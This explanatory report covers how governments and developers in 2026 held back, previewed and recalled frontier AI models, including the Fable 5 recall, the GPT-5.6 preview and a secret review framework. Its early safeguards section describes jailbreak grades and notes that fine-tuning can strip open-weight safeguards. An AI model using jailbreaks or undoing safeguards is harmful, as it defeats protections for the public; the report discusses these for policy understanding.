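# Stopping an AI model before launch and recalling it afterwards: how government holds, limited previews and recalls differ

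## What it means to hold, limit or recall an AI model

In June 2026 the United States government intervened in the release of two companies' AI models, once after launch and once before. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to end foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners at first, at the government's request.

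Both cases concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A *hold* is a delay or limit on a model's release before it reaches the public, whether a government imposes or requests it or the company chooses it. A *limited preview* is a release to a chosen group of organisations before the public has access. The GPT-5.6 preview was both a limited preview and a hold, because the partners could use the model while everyone else had to wait. A *recall* is the removal of a model that the public could already use. Strictly, only Fable 5 fits that description, because Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. But a single order took both models down, so it makes sense to treat them as one recall.

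### Weights, hosting and safeguards

The steps needed to stop a model depend on where its weights are. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that a model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a hosted model, such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud provider's. Users send requests and receive answers but never get a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access between fully private and fully open models. A company can offer the model only inside an app, let other firms' software send it requests through a programming interface (API), or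 let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes. The company keeps the weights in all three cases.

A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off an account or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists these controls and notes that a developer loses all of them over a copy once somebody has downloaded it.

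Safeguards are the training, filters, access limits and monitoring that a company uses to try to prevent misuse. Companies combine them in layers. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-5.6 is trained to refuse prohibited requests, and automated classifiers check its output as it appears. In riskier cases, generation can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and suspicious activity can trigger a review of the whole account.

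A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three grades by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block as a margin for error. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model immune to all jailbreaks. If that is right, finding a jailbreak does not by itself show that a model is unusually dangerous, and a regulator has to ask how much the jailbreak unlocks and whether other models already provide the same capabilities.

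Most of these layers no longer apply once a developer publishes the weights, because classifiers and account reviews run on the company's servers and people who download the model run it elsewhere. Only the safeguards trained into the weights remain, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo them.

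### The stages of a release

A model's first users are the company's own staff. At this stage the company normally decides alone whether to stop the model, which it can do without customers noticing by restricting which employees can run it or halting work on it. Governments have less power over the model then than they do later. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping from its definition of "general-purpose AI model" until they reach the market. American export controls can apply even to a model used only inside a company, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person within the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access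 to Fable 5* (2026).

Outside testing usually follows. In the weeks before Fable 5 came out, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined Anthropic's own teams in attacking the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Such testers report what they find, but the company decides whether to launch, unless a government has separate legal power to block it. Stopping the model at this point postpones the launch, and nobody outside the company loses a tool they were relying on.

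In a limited preview, selected outsiders start using the model for real work. Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The GPT-5.6 preview went to around 20 companies, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and they used it through OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex. The company can end a preview by closing a short list of accounts. The partners then lose a model they may have begun to build on, while everyone else keeps waiting for access. A preview also gives the company information that testing alone does not. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its safeguards got in the way of customers' legitimate work, and it needed customers doing that work to find out.

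General access begins when the public can use the model through an app or an API, and stopping it after that point is a recall. The company can still turn the model off, but more people and more software depend on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Fable 5 on their cloud platforms, and Anthropic had to re-enable access there as well as on its own services. Other firms had built the model into their products. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to search their internal tools and automated workflows for connections to the two models, since some software adopts a developer's newest model automatically.

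The last stage is publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues call this step one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Sites that host the files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take them down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for casual misusers but a weak one for determined misusers, who can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the developer would face much the same problem without having chosen to publish them.

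Developers do not all pass through these stages, or at the same speed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares the gap between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights:

| Model | Days from announcement to published weights |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 264 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss | 0 |

Developers of the models in the bottom row could not withdraw them once the public had access, so any hold had to come before the announcement. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was a hosted model for eleven days, during which Moonshot could have switched it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips to run Kimi K3, so many of the people who can download its published weights cannot use it.

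Researchers are also looking for arrangements between hosting a model and publishing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses splitting a model between the user's device and the company's server, and releasing an encrypted copy that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Either would leave the developer some control over a model that is partly in other people's hands. Both have unsolved technical problems, and the split version might make it easier to steal the rest of the model.

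### Recalling a hosted model and recalling a car

Recalling a hosted AI model requires cooperation only from the companies running the servers. When they stop answering requests, every user loses access, including those who have not heard about the recall. A car recall, by contrast, depends on owners bringing their cars in, and some never do. Companies can also repair a hosted model on their servers, without users having to install anything. Fable 5 came back this way on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

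Shutting off a model centrally can cut off more users than intended, whereas a carmaker can recall only the cars from one production run. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

A recall does not undo what the model has already produced. If someone used Fable 5 during its first three days to find flaws in a piece of software, they still had the list of flaws after the recall. Anthropic had required customers to accept 30-day retention of their data so that it could study jailbreaks. A company with such records may be able to work out who obtained what, but it cannot get the material back. The company also keeps the model's weights after a recall, and can go on studying and using them internally unless the order forbids that too.

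A carmaker can recall a car more easily than a developer can recall an open-weight model, because the carmaker can usually trace the owners and write to them. The developer has no list of who holds copies and cannot see what they have done with them. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep running it.

### "Withdrawal" and "recall" in EU law

The EU AI Act has its own definitions, which draw different distinctions. Under Article 3, *withdrawal* is any measure meant to keep "an AI system in the supply chain" from being available on the market. For a system that deployers already have, *recall* is any measure aimed at returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or "disabling the use" of it. Deployers are people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Amendments in 2026 changed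 some neighbouring definitions but not these two, as the current text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

Switching off a hosted model fits the third kind of recall, disabling its use. Withdrawal is harder to apply because it suits a physical product that has left the factory but is still in a warehouse. The nearest equivalent for a hosted model might be one that a cloud platform has received but not yet offered to its customers.

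Both definitions refer to an AI system, meaning roughly the finished product. Article 3 has no matching definitions for a model, the trained network inside the system. Yet Article 93, which concerns general-purpose models, allows the European Commission to request that a provider "withdraw or recall the model". The definitions most likely apply to models by analogy, but the Act does not settle this.

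The Act also draws the line between "before" and "after" release differently. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The definition has no minimum number of customers, so a limited preview that included a few European companies could count, even if the public did not yet have access.

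### Orders, requests and company choices

The same limit on a model can come about in three ways, which leave the company with different amounts of freedom. One is an order, which the company is legally required to obey. The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic was an order, issued under the department's export-control powers. Anthropic obeyed it while disputing the grounds. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls.

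At the other end, a company decides for itself to hold a model back and can reverse that decision without anyone's permission. In April 2026 Anthropic shared an earlier Mythos model with selected partners instead of the public, a decision that The Information compared with OpenAI's preview in June. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, also limited early access to its open-weight model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tried it first, API access followed, and Z.AI released the weights only after safety evaluations were complete. This is Z.AI's own account, since its staff co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues that describes the release.

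A request is harder to classify, because its force depends on what the company expects to happen if it refuses. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, since the executive order on AI that President Trump had signed on 2 June provides for a voluntary framework and does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). But the order against Anthropic was still in force when OpenAI began its preview, so OpenAI had a recent example of what the government could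 do by other means. OpenAI said that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, and that it was going along because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Its explanation suggests that it expected refusing to delay the wider release more than agreeing would, whether or not anyone had threatened it.

In Europe, too, a recall "request" may be mandatory. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" a recall, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats as a power to require one.

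Most government bodies that test frontier models cannot stop them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models through voluntary agreements with developers. The government has since renamed it, and its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than three times CAISI's staff and, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, more influence within its own government, but it has no direct regulatory powers.

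## Holds before launch: the June 2026 executive order and GPT-5.6

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave American agencies a way to examine a frontier model before its release, but no new power to block the release. Companies would voluntarily show their most capable models to the government, and the two sides would agree on which outside organisations should get them next. The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. Less than halfway through that period, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

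### What Section 3 sets up

Most of the order is about defending government and infrastructure networks against cyberattacks. Section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", covers the release of AI models. It puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence, and CISA helps to protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department, which contains both CAISI and the export-control bureau BIS, has only a consulting role.

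The agencies' first job is to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers score different models in the same way. The order does not list the tasks, but OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 give an idea of what testers look for. OpenAI tested whether the model could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox web browsers and combine those flaws into a complete attack without human help.

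The agencies then set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count towards it, so a model that was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The wording leaves some doubt about whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) takes it to include deciding which systems meet the threshold. That seems the better reading, since somebody has to answer a company that asks about its model. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the final decision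 belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more than NIST about how attackers exploit software, but it has much less practice at explaining its decisions in public.

Alongside the benchmark, the agencies have to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition, since the threshold is secret and the developer may not be able to tell. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the company's intellectual property and guard against leaks. The developer and the government also choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early.

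The partner stage is meant to give defenders a head start, because a model that finds software flaws quickly is useful to both attackers and defenders. Defenders who get it first can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The order also directs Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Some of the partners might therefore come from these groups.

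Section 3 ends with a clause saying it must not be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

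The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees a "stark contradiction" between the clause and the government's conduct. It argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now controls releases through the equivalent of a licence. The contradiction is weaker in law than in practice, because the government did not base its directive to Anthropic on Section 3. But a company would have been wrong to read the clause as a promise that the government would not interfere with its releases.

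### What the 30 days cover

Under the text published by the White House, the government gets access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service's explainer, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, follows the order's wording, but news reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), for example, says companies submit models for testing up to 30 days "before releasing them to the public".

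The order therefore describes a sequence in which only the first stage has a time limit:

| Stage | Who can use the model | Longest duration under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Federal agencies | 30 days |
| Early access | Trusted partners | No limit |
| General release | The public | Not applicable |

Suppose a company gives the government a covered model on 1 September and allows the full 30 days, so its partners get the model on 1 October. If the public gets it six weeks later, on 12 November, that is more than ten weeks after the government did, yet nobody has exceeded the 30 days. The order sets no minimum, and because the arrangement is voluntary, a company could offer the government a week or nothing. The order also does not specify when the 30 days would run if a company skipped the partner stage and released the model directly to the public.

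The government's request on GPT-5.6 added a partner stage that OpenAI had not planned, and the executive order does not limit how long such a stage can last. The request did not extend the government's own time with the model before partners got it.

### The draft that Trump did not sign in May

Trump had postponed signing an earlier version of the order in May. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that this version gave the government 90 days, and quotes Politico, which called the cut to 30 days "the AI industry's latest victory". A commentator quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* disagreed. He called the shorter window a very small concession and found the signed order otherwise almost identical to the leaked May text. He considered the result a fairly major win for officials who worry about AI safety, but thought it was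 a mistake because it prepared the ground for licensing.

Both readings are partly right. Cutting the review by two thirds could save a company two months on a launch, which is a long time in a market where competitors release new models every few weeks. But if the commentator's comparison is right, the order kept the parts that give officials the most discretion, the secret threshold and the joint choice of partners. A limit on the government's own access also helps a company less if the next stage has no limit.

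The government already had a way to test models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that on 5 May the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The June executive order added a second process, which security agencies would lead.

### GPT-5.6 from briefing to clearance

OpenAI had said by 5 June, within days of the order, that it would comply, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). The directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came a week later.

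OpenAI was then preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. It briefed the government on its plans and the models' capabilities. In response, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release. The request did not come from the NSA, which would later decide which models were covered.

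Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer. He added that OpenAI had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long-term model", according to *The Gate With No Test Suite*, a pseudonymous Substack essay by sacredloopjason.

The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 organisations. Altman publicly called it "bad news" and wrote that GPT-5.6 was launching in "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". In its announcement, OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

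Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing the customers. OpenAI's announcement mentions only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose them and told officials afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that the government approved them under the executive order. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, also report that customers needed government clearance, but add that, according to OpenAI, the company shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's description does not make clear whether the government could veto a customer or only comment. The list of customers was due to grow the following week.

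"Under the executive order" is also too strong. The order provides for choosing partners jointly, but only for covered frontier models and only through the framework, and in June the agencies had finished neither the threshold nor the framework. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it was staging the release at the government's request because the framework did not yet exist. Officials were using the order's idea of trusted partners before any of its procedures were in place.

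OpenAI's published test results did not clearly justify a hold. In the browser tests, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell below "Critical", the cyber risk threshold in its safety policy. It had also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks. But Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, while producing only about a third as much text. Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed officials in Washington in April, and they had reason to worry about Sol too, even though OpenAI had placed it below "Critical".

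The case for holding back the two smaller models looks weaker. OpenAI describes Terra as roughly matching its earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price, so it adds little to what customers can already buy. But OpenAI also found that all three models improved strongly on ExploitGym, another exploitation benchmark, when given more time to reason, so officials may have had some grounds for including the smaller two.

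OpenAI gave a second reason for the staged release, which was that benchmarks cannot capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools. It said this uncertainty and the jump in the model's capabilities were why it paired GPT-5.6 with stronger safeguards and "a phased release". This seems to conflict with Altman's statement that he had been planning an open launch. Perhaps OpenAI had planned a milder form of staging, or perhaps it was making the best of a decision it disliked. Altman's statement is probably the better guide to what would have happened without the request, because he described a specific plan and had no obvious reason to annoy the White House by inventing it.

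On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The government had only asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and the preview had by then lasted 12 days. Fable 5, which the government had forced offline, had already been back on the market for a week. The clearance came more than three weeks before the agencies' deadline for defining a covered frontier model, so officials did not apply the standard that the order had told them to write.

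### Could OpenAI have refused?

The order contains no penalty for refusing, so OpenAI could have gone ahead with the open launch on 26 June. It could also have made a smaller concession, such as holding back Sol while releasing Terra and Luna.

But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and Sol's cyber capabilities were close to those of the models in that case. Roytburg and Nolan put Sol only slightly behind Mythos 5. OpenAI could not be sure that the Commerce Department would treat it the same way, but it would have struggled to explain to customers or investors why it had taken the risk.

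OpenAI also had other business with the government at stake. The Center for American Progress points to a dispute that began in February between the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) and Anthropic over the terms of a contract for classified systems. The department then tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". During that dispute, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work. The think tank argues that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every later frontier model, and that the process is voluntary "in name only". Its article is openly hostile to the administration, but the think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

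Fear of an export-control order does not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had agreed to government review by 5 June, before the Fable 5 directive. That agreement covered showing models to the government, a much smaller concession than delaying a launch, but it suggests that OpenAI already saw some benefit in cooperating. OpenAI also wanted to influence the rules. Its announcement mentions working with the administration on the framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases", and it would have had less say in both if it had just ignored a White House request.

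OpenAI says it chose the fastest way to a wide release. But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, referred to the "tools at our disposal" for dealing with companies that do not follow the voluntary path. The bureau's main tools are export controls, which it had just used on Anthropic. Kessler spoke after OpenAI had made its decision, so his remark cannot have caused it, but it supports the view that refusing carried a risk. It was also a warning to any company planning a launch later in the year.

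The two accounts are compatible, because officials could have made every other route to a wide release slower. OpenAI had more freedom than Anthropic, since it weighed its options and chose one. But the government had made the alternative much less attractive, so calling the choice "voluntary" is misleading without mentioning that alternative.

The reported green light is further evidence that OpenAI's limits on the release were not entirely voluntary, since a company does not need permission to end voluntary limits. Several critics therefore describe the arrangement as a form of licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime" that relies on repurposed legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" regime with no consistent rules. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a risk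 consultancy's assessment, describes OpenAI as limiting the release "under pressure".

The GPT-5.6 episode resembled licensing in that OpenAI waited for permission. But calling it licensing is too generous to the government, because an ordinary licensing scheme has published rules on what applicants must show and how long a decision should take, and OpenAI had no published rules on either.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

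The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff presented the finished version to a larger group of companies.

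The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access leaks or steals a model). The official answered that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There is a reasonable security argument for hiding the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It is harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing how long the government keeps a model or what it promises not to do with it.

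A company that was not at the meetings cannot prepare for the process. Foreign governments have a similar problem. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who the trusted partners would be and whether any foreign government could be one. The meetings also covered open-source models, though Axios' sources did not elaborate. Those models would fit the order's sequence awkwardly, because a developer cannot limit a model to trusted partners once it has published the weights.

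Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that review work the public should see.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress listed what outsiders did not know about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). His questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to bodies such as the UK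 AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5 before its launch.

### Which companies and launches went through the process

The White House has confirmed discussions with companies but announced no agreements after the August meetings, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. These companies had seen the rules, but they had not necessarily promised to submit a model and could still decline to use the framework.

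Meta's presence is interesting if an earlier claim by sacredloopjason is right. According to the essay, Meta is the only major American developer without a voluntary review agreement, and officials have used confidential emails to press it to accept one. Such private pressure would be consistent with Kessler's remark, but the essay is weak evidence that it happened.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September, a month after the agencies finished the framework. It was the first model OpenAI placed above its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, so the NSA's threshold very likely covered it. OpenAI again released the model in stages. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI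 kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) also describes a release limited to businesses at first.

The staged launch does not prove that the government asked for it, although it resembles the order's sequence of partners first and the public later. OpenAI had its own reasons to stage the launch of a model it considered critically dangerous in the wrong hands, and Anthropic had released Mythos to selected partners in April, before the order existed.

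An ordinary launch also does not prove that the government didn't review the model first. Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, xAI's newer Grok models and Meta's Muse Wonder all came after the framework was ready. Any of them could have spent 30 days with the government before the public heard of it, because the order does not require the NSA or the developer to announce that a model is covered or has been reviewed. GPT-5.6 is unusual mainly because OpenAI and Altman chose to talk about the request. If a company agreed to a similar hold and kept quiet, customers would see only a later launch date.

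In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met with Trump and then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", an agreement with the White House that is separate from the June framework. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it focuses on independent audits and on companies' internal controls, such as monitoring what a model can do and making sure that it does not break into other systems. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

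On 3 December the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the task force's goals. The companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An auditor's findings might persuade a company to delay a model voluntarily. Unlike the June framework, the commitment is public, so outsiders will at least know what the companies promised.

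## Previews limited to selected partners

Partner-only previews existed before the White House asked OpenAI to add one. On 7 April 2026, eight weeks before Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of organisations that maintain widely used software. On 26 June, the US government approved a set of American organisations to resume using Claude Mythos 5, which a government order had taken offline. On 30 September, Google began a preview of Gemini 4 Argon similar to Anthropic's.

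A limited preview falls between withholding a model and releasing it. All three previews focused mainly on cybersecurity, where giving defenders a head start makes the most sense.

### How companies choose partners

Anthropic itself picked the partners for Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists 11 of them: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. On 2 June it announced about 150 more in more than 15 countries, again without naming them. Many came from industries with few members in the first group,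 such as power, water and healthcare.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) contains the closest thing to a published criterion for choosing partners. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements before they got access. The scale of potential harm explains why the list includes so many large suppliers, but it would not help an organisation work out whether it qualified. Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimates, and it may have chosen some partners on other grounds.

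Anthropic had been discussing Mythos Preview with American officials since before the April announcement, and it said the June expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with them and others. It did not say that officials approved the choice of partners.

Google distributed Argon through its Fairwind Program, launched on 2 September with an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026), Google's vice-president for security and privacy, writes in the launch post, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, that the program gives priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and core technology platforms. Fairwind already had more than 650 partners, but only some got Argon at first. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) describes "a very limited group of testers".

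Google has published more than Anthropic about how organisations get access. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, an organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team, and Google then checks its security history and ethical record. Google refers applicants that are not yet Cloud customers to its guide for new customers. Google does not publish what an applicant must show to pass these checks.

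Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Argon was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Officials may have had a say in who got Argon, since the June order provides for a joint choice of partners. But Google had built its list of partners before it announced the model, and it describes only its own checks on them.

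### Mythos 5 returns to American organisations

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest protections it had ever used. Two weeks after both went offline, the government approved the return of Mythos 5, but only to what Anthropic calls "a set of US organizations". GPT-5.6 reached its first 20 or so partners the same day.

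Anthropic has not published the number of organisations, their names or the wording of the permission. It refers only to the government's "approval", which could mean an export licence, a change to the order or something less formal.

It also did not specify whether the approval covered these organisations' foreign employees. The order had covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and an American bank's security team may well include some. If the approval did not extend to them, the bank had to deny them access to the model.

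A rule against access by foreign nationals is workable when only a short list of partners has the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, but an employer can find out which of its staff are foreign nationals and withhold accounts from them. This may partly explain why Mythos 5 came back five days before Fable 5, even though it had weaker safeguards. Officials seem to have been more comfortable with known users having the less protected model than with the public having the better protected one.

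The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. That day, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to give Mythos 5 to its other partners, both American and foreign. Anthropic no longer needed permission under the controls, so the government may have attached conditions, or Anthropic may have been deferring to officials voluntarily, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.6. An update on 1 July announced that access to both models was "now restored", but did not specify whether this included every partner.

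### What partners may do and what they report

Glasswing partners use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to scan code, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks). It set aside up to $100 million in credits for this work. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

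Google's published rules for Fairwind let partners use its cyber models for tasks that could also serve an attacker, such as reverse engineering and malware analysis, but only for defence or academic research. Only a partner's internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams may have access. The partner must track what those employees do and protect their logins against phishing, and it may not share or resell access.

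These precautions matter because partners often get a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Google planned to give trusted defenders, and its own internal teams, a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. Someone who took over a partner's account could then do what the public version's safeguards are meant to prevent. Each new partner adds accounts to protect, so a company that admits more organisations in response to complaints about exclusivity also takes on more risk.

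The reporting arrangements are looser. Glasswing partners are to share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by early July, on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose. Google used feedback from early testers to adjust Argon's guardrails. Neither company's public description of its programme includes a requirement for partners to tell the government what they find. Officials may get some of this information from Anthropic, which agreed on 30 June to take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the executive order set up.

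When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it tells the maintainers first and publishes the details only after they have a fix. In the meantime, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the details. Anthropic can later use the hash to prove what it knew and when, without having revealed the flaw to attackers.

### What ends a preview

The previews of Mythos Preview and Argon both began without an end date but ended very differently. The return of Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it was also the first step in undoing a recall.

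| Preview | Who decided on the partners | Number of partners | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Anthropic | About 50, then about 200 | Members moved to a permanent programme in October |
| Claude Mythos 5, partial return on 26 June | The US government approved them | Not published | The government lifted its controls on 30 June |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from 30 September | Google, with any government role undisclosed | Some of Fairwind's 650 or more | General release on 13 October |

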